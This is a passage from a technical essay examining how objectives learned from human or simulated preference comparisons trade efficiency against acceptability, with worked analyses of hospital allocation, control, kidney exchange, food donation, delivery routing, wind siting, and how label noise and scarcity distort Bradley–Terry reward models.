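It is hard to say which feature of the training data produced the difference between the plots, because one setting has three times as many pairs as the other and also has no errors. Masti and colleagues do not plot the two combinations that would separate these causes, but the table includes them. At 448 pairs, removing the errors lowers the number of wins from 50.6 to 48.4. Keeping the 10% error rate and tripling the number of pairs raises it from 50.6 to 52. To the extent that wins are a guide, the shortage of pairs did more harm than the errors. But wins are a poor guide to the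 shape of ΔJ, since a plan can lose a lot of efficiency and still win if ΔR is slightly larger.

### Was the hump a mistake?

A rise in ΔJ may be justified, because the evaluator's view of a plan changes with the context, and the amount of efficiency worth giving up may change with it. The best possible ΔJ could also jump, because opening a temporary site adds its whole fee to J in one step. Judging whether the hump was a mistake would require a third curve showing the ΔJ of the plan with the lowest J + R in each context, which Masti and colleagues do not provide.

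The researchers could have computed or at least approximated the minimum composite score, since J and R are both known formulas in a simulation. Finding the exact minimum might be difficult because R is not convex, but even the best composite score among the sampled plans would have given a benchmark that the learned objective should meet. Without such a benchmark, the experiment suggests miscalibration but does not measure it.

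The two plots support a weaker conclusion. Both use the same allocation problem and evaluator, so the ideal curve must also be the same. Assuming that each context has a single best plan, two clearly different ΔJ curves cannot both match it. If the gains are comparable, then wherever the first setting has the higher ΔJ, its composite score is worse by roughly the difference between the curves. The evaluator did not need to accept that loss, because a better-trained objective avoided it.

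"Miscalibrated" may be the wrong word for this part of the loss. Giving up more efficiency for about the same acceptability is closer to waste. Miscalibration would mean that the higher ΔJ had brought a higher ΔR, but not enough to justify the loss. Averages over seeds and the description "comparable" are too imprecise to divide the loss between waste and miscalibration, and neither plot shows whether the remaining ΔJ in the cleaner setting was the right amount.

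### Losses that the learned objective cannot register

The compression to 30 coordinates may be one source of waste. This is an inference from the formulas, and Masti and colleagues do not discuss it.

They emphasise that the compression affects only training and that the solver works with all 216 variables afterwards. This is true of the constraints. The learned cost, however, still depends only on the 30 directions. If W is the matrix that holds those directions, H_z and q_z are the learned coefficients in the compressed coordinates, and μ is the average sampled plan, the conversion back is

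H = W H_z Wᵀ and q = W q_z − Hμ

If a change v to a plan u is at right angles to all 30 directions (Wᵀv = 0), then Hv = 0 and qᵀv = 0, so f(u + v) = f(u). The learned objective gives both plans the same score, regardless of how the change affects travel costs.

Many such changes are possible. With the set of open sites fixed, the 207 patient numbers must match nine county totals, which leaves 198 independent ways to vary them. At most 30 of these can affect the learned cost, so at least 168 do not. Capacity limits and the ban on negative numbers restrict how far the solver can move in those 168 directions, but they do not steer it toward the cheaper end.

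Suppose that one county sends 10 patients to hospital A at a travel cost of 5 each, and another sends 10 to hospital B at 6 each, for a total of 110. If the two groups swap hospitals, at 20 and 25 each, the total rises to 450. Each hospital still has the same number of patients, and R is unchanged unless the swap affects the largest single transfer. The simulated evaluator, which takes J into account, would strongly prefer the original plan. But if the swap lies outside the 30 directions, the learned objective scores the two plans equally, and the solver may return either.

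This could not happen with J, because J penalises every journey. The weakness arises because Masti and colleagues discard J, even though it is known exactly, and train the network to recover both J and R from the labels. More labels would not solve the problem, since the 30 directions depend on the sampled plans and not on the comparisons. Some of the efficiency loss that remains with 1,344 clean labels may therefore be unrelated to acceptability.

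It is impossible to tell from the published results how much efficiency the solution lost unnecessarily. The compression keeps the directions in which the sampled plans differed most, and these may include most of the changes that raise J substantially. An experimenter could find out by solving the problem again, minimising J while holding the learned score at its optimum. Any fall in J would be efficiency that the original solution had lost without improving the score.

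### Was efficiency compromised?

Masti and colleagues conclude that the learned objectives can improve perceived fairness "without compromising nominal efficiency". This is hard to reconcile with their plots, which show a positive efficiency loss, ΔJ, in both settings. When discussing the plots, they more accurately describe a "reduced efficiency cost" for the larger, cleaner training set.

They might mean that the loss was small, but they do not report ΔJ as a percentage of the nominal plan's J, which a reader would need to judge that. Or they might mean that the gain in acceptability outweighed the loss, which is what a win shows. Even then, a hospital manager with a fixed transport budget would want to know how much efficiency was lost. The claim is sound if it refers to computing time, since a convex quadratic keeps the problem within reach of standard solvers, but computing time is separate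 from the efficiency of the plan.

Whether the gain outweighed the loss depends on how J and R are scaled, because the composite score adds them with equal weight. If the five features lie between 0 and 1, R can reach about 400. J is the travel cost of every patient plus the fees for any temporary sites, so its size depends on the currency and the number of patients. If J ran into the millions, differences in R would hardly affect the ranking of most plans. If the program had scaled J down to a number near 1, almost any improvement in R would have counted as a win. Masti and colleagues do not state the scaling they used, so we cannot tell from 52 wins out of 52 how much extra travel a given improvement in acceptability is worth.

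### What would change with real evaluators

Masti and colleagues point out that human choices or ratings could replace the formula without any change to the network or the solver. They list experiments with real people as future work.

One remaining question is how to obtain enough answers. Respondents in the kidney exchange survey by Freedman and colleagues made 28 choices each on average, and at that rate 448 comparisons would take 16 respondents and 1,344 would take 48. Those respondents would not all want the same thing. Randomly flipping labels simulates the occasional mistakes of one evaluator with settled preferences, but not the disagreements in a group where some members care most about short journeys and others about keeping beds free. In such a group, there may be no single correct label to flip. Masti and colleagues leave conflicting preferences to future work as well.

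Another difficulty is how to present the plans to human evaluators. The simulated evaluator computes five features from 207 patient numbers, but no person could compare two tables of that size and say which was fairer. Someone would have to turn each plan into a map or a short summary, and in doing so would decide what the evaluators notice. The evaluators would also have to weigh each plan's cost in their heads, whereas the formula adds it.

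Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) studied a related problem in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*. (MTurk is Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks.) They built an online platform where users choose between policies for deciding which COVID-19 patients should get scarce hospital resources. Their procedure for learning people's preferences had outperformed its rivals in simulations, and they wanted to check whether it would do so with real users. It selects each user's comparisons so that a moderate number is enough. Masti and colleagues choose comparisons at random, which is harmless when a formula answers instantly but would waste a doctor's or patient's time.

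## How do gains and losses vary in other decision problems?

In other problems, the efficiency loss ranges from almost nothing to a twelvefold rise in a quantity that the evaluator never judged. Control engineering provides the most precise measurements, because researchers can run a simulated machine hundreds of times under different objectives. Studies of kidney exchange, food donation, delivery routes and wind farms are less precise, but they draw on the judgements or habits of real people.

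### Three masses on springs

Krupa and colleagues simulated three objects in a row, connected by springs. The controller can push or pull the two outer objects and has to bring all three to rest at fixed positions. It uses model predictive control, so it replans at every step.

In the first experiment, the simulated evaluator prefers the motion with the lower score. Each step adds to the score 40 times the square of each object's displacement, 5 times the square of its velocity and 0.2 times the square of each force. An object 0.3 units out of place adds 3.6, while a force of 1, the largest allowed, adds 0.2.

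Krupa and colleagues generated 50 motions with randomly tuned controllers, drew pairs from them and labelled each pair with the formula. They then fitted a cost function of the same general form but with unknown weights, so a perfect fit was possible, unlike in the hospital experiment. For each number of training pairs, they trained 20 versions and kept the one that correctly predicted the most labels in a separate set of 500 pairs. They ran the resulting controller 200 times.

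| Training pairs | Test labels predicted | Average cost (controller with the true formula = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 82.6% | 1.833 |
| 20 | 92.0% | 1.355 |
| 60 | 94.8% | 1.108 |
| 100 | 95.0% | 1.230 |
| 400 | 99.4% | 1.043 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 1.013 |

The evaluator's formula is the only standard here, so there is no separate objective J that could get worse, and the amount by which the cost exceeds 1 is roughly the regret. Learning from 20 comparisons removes 57% of the excess cost of random weights. After that, improvement is slower and less regular. Going from 400 comparisons to 1,000 lowers the average cost by only 0.03.

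The fitted weights were often very different from the true ones. The evaluator's formula has separate terms for each displacement, velocity and force, whereas the learned versions usually included sizeable terms for combinations of them. The controllers still performed well, so an engineer could rely on such an objective for this task but could not infer the evaluator's priorities from it.

### An evaluator who cares only about speed

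In the second experiment, Krupa and colleagues changed the rule so that the evaluator prefers the motion with the shorter settling time, which is the number of steps until the objects' combined displacement falls to 0.1 or less and stays there. They also removed the limit on force so that the controllers could settle faster.

They tried two versions of the rule. One ignores force. The other uses it to break ties, so when two motions settle equally fast, the evaluator prefers the one with the lower peak force.

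| Training pairs | Speed only: median settling time | Speed only: average peak force | Force breaks ties: median settling time | Force breaks ties: average peak force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 10 steps | 0.52 | 10 steps | 0.52 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.53 | 16 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 7 | 3.06 | 9 | 3.21 |
| 400 | 5 | 5.48 | 9 | 2.38 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 6.38 | 8 | 2.38 |

With 1,000 labels based only on speed, the controller settled in half the time that random controllers took, but its average peak force was about 12 times as high. Nothing in the labels discouraged force, so the controller used as much as helped it settle faster. Increasing the number of labelled pairs from 400 to 1,000 raised the peak force by another 16% and left the median settling time at 5 steps, although the slowest run improved from 9 steps to 6.

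On a real machine, forces of that size might wear out a motor or break something. If an engineer asked people to compare only how quickly the machine settled, she could not detect this risk from their labels, however many she collected. The force limit in the first experiment would have prevented such forces, because a controller must satisfy its constraints whatever the learned objective is. An attribute that nobody judges is therefore safe only if J or a constraint covers it.

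(Random controllers are also a weak benchmark for speed. The motions in the training data already had a median settling time of 6 steps.)

The speed-only controller is the better of the two, even for the evaluator who uses force to break ties, because that evaluator's rule puts speed strictly first. Under this rule, a controller that settles in 5 steps ranks above one that settles in 8, however hard it pushes. The tie-break seems to solve the problem, since it reduces the peak force from 6.38 to 2.38 and adds only three steps, but the rule does not allow any speed to be traded for lower force.

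The gentler behaviour probably comes from the limits of the fitted function. Settling time is a whole number and was typically small, so ties must have been common, and force would have decided many of the labels. A weighted sum of squares cannot represent a strict priority across every possible motion, so it has to give force some weight even where the evaluator would have given it none. An engineer might well like the result, but the trade-off between speed and force came from the model and the mix of training pairs, not from the evaluator.

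### Predicting labels well and controlling badly

Engineers usually check a learned objective by counting how many unseen labels it predicts correctly. In these experiments, that count did not reliably indicate how well the controller would perform.

In the first experiment, the model trained on 100 pairs predicted 95.0% of the test labels correctly and the model trained on 60 predicted 94.8%, a difference of one pair out of 500. Yet the controller using the model trained on 100 pairs had more than twice the excess cost, 23% against 10.8%.

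The tie-break experiment produced a worse failure. The model trained on 20 pairs predicted 90.6% of labels, compared with about 83% for random weights, but its controller took a median of 16 steps to settle, while random controllers took 10. In at least one run, it had not settled when the simulation ended after 30 steps. Control can also improve while accuracy falls. When the number of training pairs rose from 400 to 1,000, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 94.2%, but the median settling time improved from 9 steps to 8 and the slowest run from 17 to 11.

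A likely reason is that most of the test pairs were easy. Each of the 50 motions began from its own random position, and one that begins far from rest will usually have a higher cost-function value and settle later under any sensible controller. This would explain how random weights could predict more than four in five labels. But the controller has to choose among plans that all start from the same position, and a model can be poor at those finer comparisons while still predicting most of the test labels. Pairs of motions with a shared starting point would make a more relevant test.

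With a peak force of 0.51, the 20-pair model was about as gentle as the random controllers and much slower. This suggests that it learned from the ties that low force was good but had too few other examples to learn that speed came first.

For the same reason, a hospital network should not take 95% label accuracy as evidence that a learned objective will allocate patients well. Masti and colleagues avoided this mistake by scoring the plans their solver produced.

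### More acceptable at almost no cost

No formula gives R when the evaluators are real people, so field studies use substitutes, such as a survey ranking or an index of how evenly a charity distributes food. These substitutes show whether a decision moved in the direction people said they wanted, but not how much more acceptable those people would have found the result.

Of these problems, kidney exchange comes closest to gaining acceptability without losing efficiency. Patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors, and the stated objective is to arrange as many transplants as possible. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, two patients have blood type B and donors of type A. A third has type A and a donor of type B, and can swap with either of the others but not both, so two people receive kidneys whichever match the exchange chooses. The standard algorithm breaks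 such ties arbitrarily, whereas the adapted one uses the scores from the public survey.

The simulations covered five years of daily matching, with 20 runs for each algorithm. Both algorithms found transplants for about 61.7% of the pairs that entered. The rates could have differed, because breaking a tie today changes who is waiting tomorrow and could reduce later matches.

The standard algorithm matched every type of patient about equally often. With the survey scores, the young, healthy patients ranked highest found a match nearly twice as often as those ranked lowest (aged 70, heavy drinkers, with skin cancer in remission). Using the scores did not lower J, but the lowest-ranked patients were matched less often than under the standard algorithm.

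Almost all of the change affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs usually found a match under either algorithm, so the ranking rarely affected them. When Freedman and colleagues replaced the exact scores with almost equal numbers, from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order, the matches barely changed. Errors in a fitted score therefore do little harm in this problem as long as the order is right, which was not true of the springs.

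The ranking also hides disagreement. In an earlier survey of 100 people, 80 responses named age as something a policy should consider, and 10 named it as something a policy should not consider. The survey had offered age as an example, which probably raised the first number. A single set of scores cannot represent the second group's view. Freedman and colleagues offer their scores as a proof of concept and do not recommend them for a real exchange.

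The result for food donation was even better on paper. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity whose volunteers take surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations that can use it. The nominal objective is the distance each donation travels. Staff chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

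The judgements came from donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's own staff. In a first session, each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, given facts such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since its last delivery. Lee and colleagues built a separate model for each person and combined the models' rankings by vote. For every donation, each model ranks all the possible recipients and gives more points to those it ranks higher. With three recipients, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. The recipient with the highest total heads the list of recommendations.

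The researchers replayed 1,760 past donations with 23 of these models. The median journey was 5.5 miles, compared with 6.15 under the staff's decisions. Donations also went to poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6%, up from 18.3%. The Gini index, which runs from 0 when everyone gets the same to 100 when one recipient gets everything, fell from 68 to 42.

A fairer allocation with shorter journeys does not contradict the proof that ΔJ cannot be negative, because the proof compares the learned solution with the one that minimises J, and the charity's staff were not minimising distance. A dispatcher could have more than 100 donations to place on a busy day and tended to pick organisations that came easily to mind. The models removed some of the resulting inefficiency. The true ΔJ is unknown because measuring it requires a comparison with a program that always chooses the nearest eligible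 recipient. That program's journeys could not have been longer than the models' and would probably have been shorter. The replay also assumed that a volunteer would accept every trip.

It helped that the participants cared about distance themselves. Every group's models placed it among the three most important factors, so J was still part of the learned objective. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution*, a later account of the partnership with the researchers, also includes distance, along with equity, among the factors they identified as important in choosing recipients.

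The balance between distance and need depended partly on how the researchers asked. One staff member gave more weight to travel time when she compared pairs of organisations, because the questions reminded her of daily operations, but favoured income and poverty when she wrote an explicit scoring rule. She eventually chose the model built from her comparisons. Another participant preferred his own rule, even though it predicted 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought that policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case choices, so he saw the more predictive model as a worse statement of what he wanted.

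### Routes that drivers already use

Delivery companies can learn preferences more easily, from their records of past routes. *Learn-n-Route* (Canoy, Bucarey and colleagues, 2021) reports that planning software minimises distance or time, but planners often modify its routes or reuse old ones. Their reasons, which nobody has written down as a formula, may include where drivers like to stop for lunch or which customers are best served early.

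Canoy and colleagues took 201 daily plans from a small transport company and counted how often each stop followed another. If vehicles went from a bakery to a school on 8 days out of 10 and to a hotel on the other 2, the estimated probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The method turns each probability into a cost by taking the negative of its logarithm, which gives about 0.22 for the school and 1.61 for the hotel. Ordinary routing software can then minimise the total as if these costs were distances, and the route with the lowest total is the most probable one given past habits. (The method also adds a small count to every possible journey, so that a new one is unlikely but not impossible.)

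A route that only imitates the past takes no account of the kilometres driven. Canoy and colleagues therefore convert the distances into probabilities too, with nearer stops more probable, and mix the two:

mixed probability = β × probability from past routes + (1 − β) × probability from distance

Suppose the hotel is closer to the bakery, and distance alone gives the hotel 0.7 and the school 0.3. With β at 0.5, the school is still preferred, by 0.55 to 0.45. With β at 0.25, the hotel is preferred, by 0.575 to 0.425. The preference switches at β = 0.4, so someone has to choose how much weight β gives to habit relative to distance.

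The learned routes were closer to the planners' own than routes based on distance alone were, so they needed fewer corrections by hand. But over the nine months of records, a typical day at the company went from 35 stops and nine vehicles to 25 stops and six vehicles. Canoy and colleagues allowed for such changes by giving recent plans more weight. In one version, each plan counts 30% as much as the one that followed it.

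Mesa, Montoya and colleagues (2024), in *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences*, measure the loss for one Amazon route. The fastest version their software found took 172 minutes, and the version the driver followed took 177, or 2.9% longer. A compromise added half as much time, taking 174.5 minutes, and resembled the driver's route more closely than the fastest version did.

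Even the 172-minute route partly reflects drivers' preferences. The software must finish all the stops in one zone before it starts on the next, a rule Mesa and colleagues adopted because drivers usually work that way. Without this rule, the fastest route might be shorter still, and the full loss would then be more than five minutes. ΔJ does not include the efficiency lost to preferences that are already built into the constraints.

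One route is not enough to establish a typical loss, and a record of what drivers did is weaker evidence than a judgement. The driver may have known that the longer route was safer or had easier parking, in which case the extra minutes reflect something J leaves out. Or he may have repeated what he did the week before. Route records look the same in both cases, so a model that learns from them will copy bad habits along with local knowledge.

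### When the best sites are also the most scenic

The places that people value for their scenery also tend to be places where wind power is cheaper. *Scenicness assessment of onshore wind sites with geotagged photographs* (McKenna, Weinand and colleagues, 2021) compared the cost of wind power across Great Britain with 1.5 million ratings of about 212,000 photographs. Visitors to a website had scored each photograph from 1 (not scenic) to 10 (very scenic).

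The researchers used these ratings as a constraint rather than fitting an objective to them. They removed the most scenic places and calculated what was left. Excluding the top 10% would cut Britain's potential wind generation by about 18% and raise costs by 8% to 26%. Remote, hilly places tend to be both scenic and windy, so protecting them removes many of the best wind sites.

The 8% figure leaves out the cost of connecting turbines to the electricity network and treats sites individually, while the 26% figure includes that cost and combines sites into larger wind parks. It is slightly puzzling that the 26% figure is the one with connection costs, because scenic sites are generally further from the network, so including these costs ought to reduce their cost advantage. But because the two calculations also group sites differently, the gap between them does not isolate the effect of connection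 costs.

Planning decisions provide some evidence of a gain in acceptability. McKenna and colleagues studied 1,324 applications and found that each additional point of scenicness was associated with 22% lower odds of approval, after accounting for project size, year and distance to protected areas. At the average approval rate of 57%, that would mean a drop to about 51%. They found no clear relationship for solar farms, which are less conspicuous. This makes it more plausible that the view was the reason.

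Still, a scenic rating is a rough proxy for whether people will accept a wind farm, because the raters judged landscapes without being asked to imagine turbines in them. Whitelee, among Britain's largest onshore wind farms, is in the most scenic tenth, so the rule would have prevented it from being built. McKenna and colleagues also put no monetary value on acceptance, so their figures give the loss but don't show whether it is worth bearing.

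The loss also depends on what replaces the wind farm. *The Cost of Undisturbed Landscapes* (2020) estimates that, given its target for wind power, Austria would forgo at least €995,000 for each 3.5-megawatt turbine it chose not to build, counted over the turbine's lifetime. If the price of carbon dioxide emissions is low and the country can build large solar plants on open land instead, wind loses its cost advantage. Protecting the same view would then cost almost nothing, though the solar plants would change the landscape too.

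### What makes the loss large or small

Much of the variation between these problems comes from how many alternatives have a J close to the best possible and from whether the features that people judge conflict with J.

The more low-cost plans there are to choose from, the more likely it is that one of them will be highly acceptable. Suppose a planner allows any plan within 1% of the lowest cost, n plans qualify, and their acceptability is unrelated to their cost or to one another's acceptability. The chance that at least one of them is among the most acceptable tenth of all plans is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41% for five plans and 88% for 20. Real alternatives are seldom this independent. For example, 20 routes that differ only in the order of two neighbouring stops give a driver hardly more choice than one route.

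In kidney exchange, different solutions can tie exactly on the stated objective. The food charity had 380 organisations to choose from, and some needy ones were close to the donors. A delivery driver can visit dozens of stops in an enormous number of different orders, many of them within a few minutes of the fastest.

More alternatives help much less when improving one objective necessarily worsens the other. Stopping a moving object sooner takes more force, so every fast plan in the springs experiment was also a forceful one. The conflict is milder for wind farms, because some windy places aren't scenic. A country that needs little wind power can build in those places first, but it has to build in scenic places too if it wants to use nearly all its potential. McKenna and colleagues estimate that Britain's sites could supply 1,700 terawatt-hours a year in total, of which the least scenic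 quarter could supply 363 and the least scenic half 750.

In a hospital network, both conditions can change from one month to the next. When beds are plentiful, planners can usually find several allocations that are almost equally efficient, so choosing the most acceptable one should sacrifice little efficiency. As hospitals fill up, those alternatives disappear, and the same improvement in acceptability may require long journeys or a new temporary site. The efficiency loss would then rise even if the evaluators' views had not changed.

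## Why do few or noisy judgements distort the trade-off?

When evaluators provide too few labels, or too many wrong ones, the learned objective inaccurately estimates how much acceptability each decision would bring. The optimiser then gives up too much or too little efficiency by the evaluators' standards. These errors don't cancel out over many decisions, because errors in either direction worsen the composite score.

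### A one-variable illustration

An invented model shows the mechanism. A planner chooses a single number, u, and the two scores are

J = u²/2 and R = (u − a)²/2

J is lowest at u = 0, the nominal solution, and R is lowest at u = a, the evaluator's ideal. The planner knows J but has to estimate a from judgements. The estimate is a + e, where the error e has a mean of zero and a variance of σ². Minimising J plus the estimated R gives

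u = (a + e)/2

which is halfway between the cheapest decision and the estimated ideal. Putting this into the definitions of ΔJ and ΔR and averaging over the errors gives

expected ΔJ = (a² + σ²)/8

expected ΔR = (3a² − σ²)/8

Noise therefore raises the efficiency loss and lowers the acceptability gain by the same amount, σ²/8. The net benefit, (a² − σ²)/4, disappears when σ equals a. With a = 2, the results are:

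| σ | Expected ΔJ | Expected ΔR | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 1.375 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.625 | 0.375 | −1.25 |

The average loss rises even though the errors average zero, because J gets steeper further from its lowest point. Without error, the planner chooses u = 1, where J is 0.5. An error of +1 raises J to 1.125, while an error of −1 lowers it only to 0.125, so the average is 0.625.

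Errors smaller in magnitude than a leave u between 0 and a. Every decision in that range is on the efficient frontier, so these errors cause miscalibration but no waste. Larger errors push u outside that range. With e = 3, the planner chooses u = 2.5, which overshoots the evaluator's ideal. Choosing u = 1.5 would be just as acceptable and would reduce J from 3.125 to 1.125. With e = −3, the planner chooses u = −0.5, which is worse than the nominal solution on both J and R.

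The learned solution beats the nominal one on the composite score exactly when the error is smaller than a. If the errors are normally distributed and σ = 2, this happens about 68% of the time, but the average net benefit is zero. A count of wins, the measure used in the hospital experiment, can therefore be fairly high even when the average benefit has fallen to zero.

Having few judgements has the same effect as having noisy ones. If the planner averages n independent judgements of a, each with a standard deviation of 4, then σ² is 16/n. With four judgements, σ is 2 and there is no net benefit, while with 64, σ is 0.5 and the net benefit is 0.94. A bias of b that all the evaluators share lowers the net benefit by b²/4, however many people the planner asks.

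The noise can also vary with context. Suppose the planner has 64 judgements for a quiet month, 64 for a full emergency and only four for the conditions in between. Expected ΔJ is 0.53 at either end and 1 in the middle, so it has a hump even though the evaluator's ideal is the same in all three contexts. Expected ΔR falls from 1.47 at either end to 1 in the middle. If the ideal were instead further from the nominal solution in the middle context, both ΔJ and ΔR would rise there. Either cause could have contributed to the hump in the hospital data.

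### What random mistakes do to fitted utilities

Real evaluators do not report their ideal. They only pick a winner, and the Bradley–Terry model converts those choices into utilities. Suppose that evaluators prefer A to B with probability p, and that a share ε of the labels is flipped at random. The records then show A winning with probability

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

The utility difference that fits these records is ln(q/(1 − q)), which is smaller than the true one:

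| True chance that A wins | True difference | Recorded with 10% flipped | Recorded with 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 0.83 |

Flipped judgements shrink large differences proportionally more than small ones. At a flip rate of 10%, a difference of 0.41 loses about a fifth of its size, and a difference of 4.60 loses more than half. No recorded difference can exceed 2.20, because even an option that everybody prefers wins only 90% of the recorded comparisons.

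This matters when a planner weighs the learned utilities against a known objective J, which it tries to minimise. Suppose one unit of utility is worth one unit of J. A plan's J is 3 higher than its rival's, but evaluators prefer it by 4.60 units of utility, so the planner should choose it. After 10% of the labels are flipped, its recorded advantage is only 2.11, and the planner chooses the rival. Here noise makes the planner give up too little efficiency, whereas in the one-variable model it gave up too much on average. Multiplying the learned term by a constant would only partly correct the error, because the shrinkage is uneven.

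A planner that minimises the learned objective alone, as in the hospital experiment, doesn't have this problem to the same degree, because halving every score would leave the best plan unchanged. Uneven shrinkage can still change the result when the planner adds up scores from several situations. Suppose a policy is better than its rival by 4.60 in one situation and worse by 0.41 in each of seven others. The policy should win, because its advantage of 4.60 exceeds its total disadvantage of about 2.87. But if shrinkage reduces the recorded advantage to 2.11 and the recorded disadvantage to only about 2.25, the rival wins.

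### When the ordering survives

If fewer than half the labels are flipped, the better option in any pair still wins most of the comparisons between the two. The true ranking therefore agrees with more labels than any other ranking does. With unlimited labels and a model that can represent any ranking, training to maximise agreement will find the true ranking. At a flip rate of 50% the labels contain no information, and above 50% most labels favour the worse option.

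Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to rank options correctly, because any transformation that preserves the order also preserves the best option. This doesn't hold if the score is one term in a sum. They also prove that a neural network's fitted utilities approach the true ones, up to an added constant, as labels accumulate. Their proof assumes that evaluators' inconsistencies follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and extra random flips violate that assumption. For example, if A's utility exceeds B's by 2.20 and B's exceeds C's by 2.20, A's should exceed C's by about 4.4. With 10% of labels flipped at random, the differences implied by the labels are 1.52, 1.52 and 2.09. No set of utilities can reproduce all three, because the first two add up to 3.04.

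The error bound that Sun and colleagues derive shrinks slowly as labels are added when each option has many features. Under their weakest conditions, with 30 features and a fairly smooth preference function, halving the main term of the bound takes about 65,000 times as many labels. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, and a preference that depends on only a few features would be much easier to learn.

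When there are few labels, chance determines the result of some comparisons. If each label has a 30% chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong 22% of the time and the majority of nine 10% of the time. Language-model datasets usually have only one label for each pair, so the model has to infer the pattern from similar pairs instead of taking a majority vote. If two options are evenly matched and a share ε of the labels is flipped, reaching a given precision takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. This is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 6.25 times as many at 30%.

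### Information that correct labels lack

Even a perfect label records only which option won. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training procedure can always select the best language model from such labels. In their example, model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one question, an improvement worth 100, while model B answers two other questions slightly better, improvements worth 0.2 each. B wins two of the three comparisons, and the labels would be identical if the medical improvement were worth only 0.1. Training on wins and losses can still select the best model when the improvements are of similar importance.

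One alternative to simple choices is to ask people how much they would pay for the better answer. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such amounts and reported that giving an amount took 6% to 10% longer than making a simple choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. Some advantage was to be expected, since only the first model was trained on amounts. The amounts were also hypothetical, because the labellers never had to pay them.

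When J is known, the planner can also use it to bound how much an improvement in acceptability is worth. If an evaluator can see J for each plan and prefers one whose J is 8 worse than its rival's, the improvement in acceptability must be worth at least 8 units of J to her. If she then rejects a further improvement that would worsen J by another 17, that improvement is worth at most 17 units.

Graded labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" are a compromise between a simple choice and a price. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a collection of graded human judgements of AI responses. On the public test RewardBench, the model that used the grades misranked 282 pairs, compared with 433 for a model that ignored them. The average size of an error also fell from 3.8 to 0.5 points of reward, but this is weaker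 evidence because the two models' scores may not be on the same scale.

Labels may also be scarce in the contexts where they matter most. Hospitals can collect judgements more easily in quiet months, so an emergency is likely to have the fewest. Even if 448 labels were spread evenly over the 52 contexts of the hospital experiment, each context would have fewer than nine. A network fills the gaps by treating neighbouring contexts as similar, which works badly if people's views change abruptly between them, for instance once the last intensive-care bed is taken.

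The remaining problem is a model that cannot express the preference at all. Suppose evaluators like hospitals to be 80% full and dislike 60% and 100% equally, but the learned objective can only be a straight line. If most of the plans they compared were below 80%, the line will slope towards fuller hospitals and the optimiser will fill them to the limit. If most were above 80%, it will empty them as far as it can. Additional correct labels would not help. (The convex quadratic in the hospital experiment had a milder form of this limitation.)

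Random flips can also distort an inflexible model, even with unlimited data. Such a model cannot fit every comparison, so training compromises between them. Flips weaken clear preferences more than slight ones, which changes how much each comparison influences the compromise.

### How much do human evaluators disagree?

Agreement between people who compare the same two responses varies widely. *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, a 2025 paper on training control systems from preferences, puts realistic disagreement at around 25%. *TaP* (2025) reports that human annotators agreed on almost 80% of 300 randomly chosen samples, and gives 60% to 75% as the range for comparison. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people online to judge pairs from HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset published by the AI company Anthropic, and their choices matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time. The reported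 agreement between the dataset's own researchers and annotators was 63%.

Disagreement of 25% does not mean that 25% of labels are wrong. If there is one right answer and each evaluator independently misses it with probability ε, two evaluators disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has a probability of 2ε(1 − ε). Solving for ε gives the flip rate that each level of agreement implies:

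| Source of the comparison | Agreement | Implied flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators in *TaP* | almost 80% | 11% |
| Typical figure in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* | 75% | 15% |
| HH-RLHF researchers and annotators | 63% | 25% |
| Wu's participants and HH-RLHF labels | 56.1% | 33% |

The range covers most of the flip rates in the hospital experiment, where performance with 448 labels collapsed between 20% and 30%.

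Offering more options lowers agreement. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators each chose one of four labels. All three agreed on 39.18% of items, two of the three agreed on 52.54%, and all three differed on 8.29%. Pairs of annotators therefore agreed 57% of the time on average, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The implied flip rates make sense only if there is a single right answer, which a divided group may not have. Wu cites research that found preferences diverged for systematic reasons in more than 30% of examples.

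*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares human labels with the programmed reward for two tasks in which a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen. The labels contradicted the reward in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in the other. The paper treats this as noise, but purely random mistakes should not push the rate above 50%. The people may have been judging something other than the programmed reward, such as how natural the movement looked. If so, the reward is a poor standard for deciding which labels are wrong.

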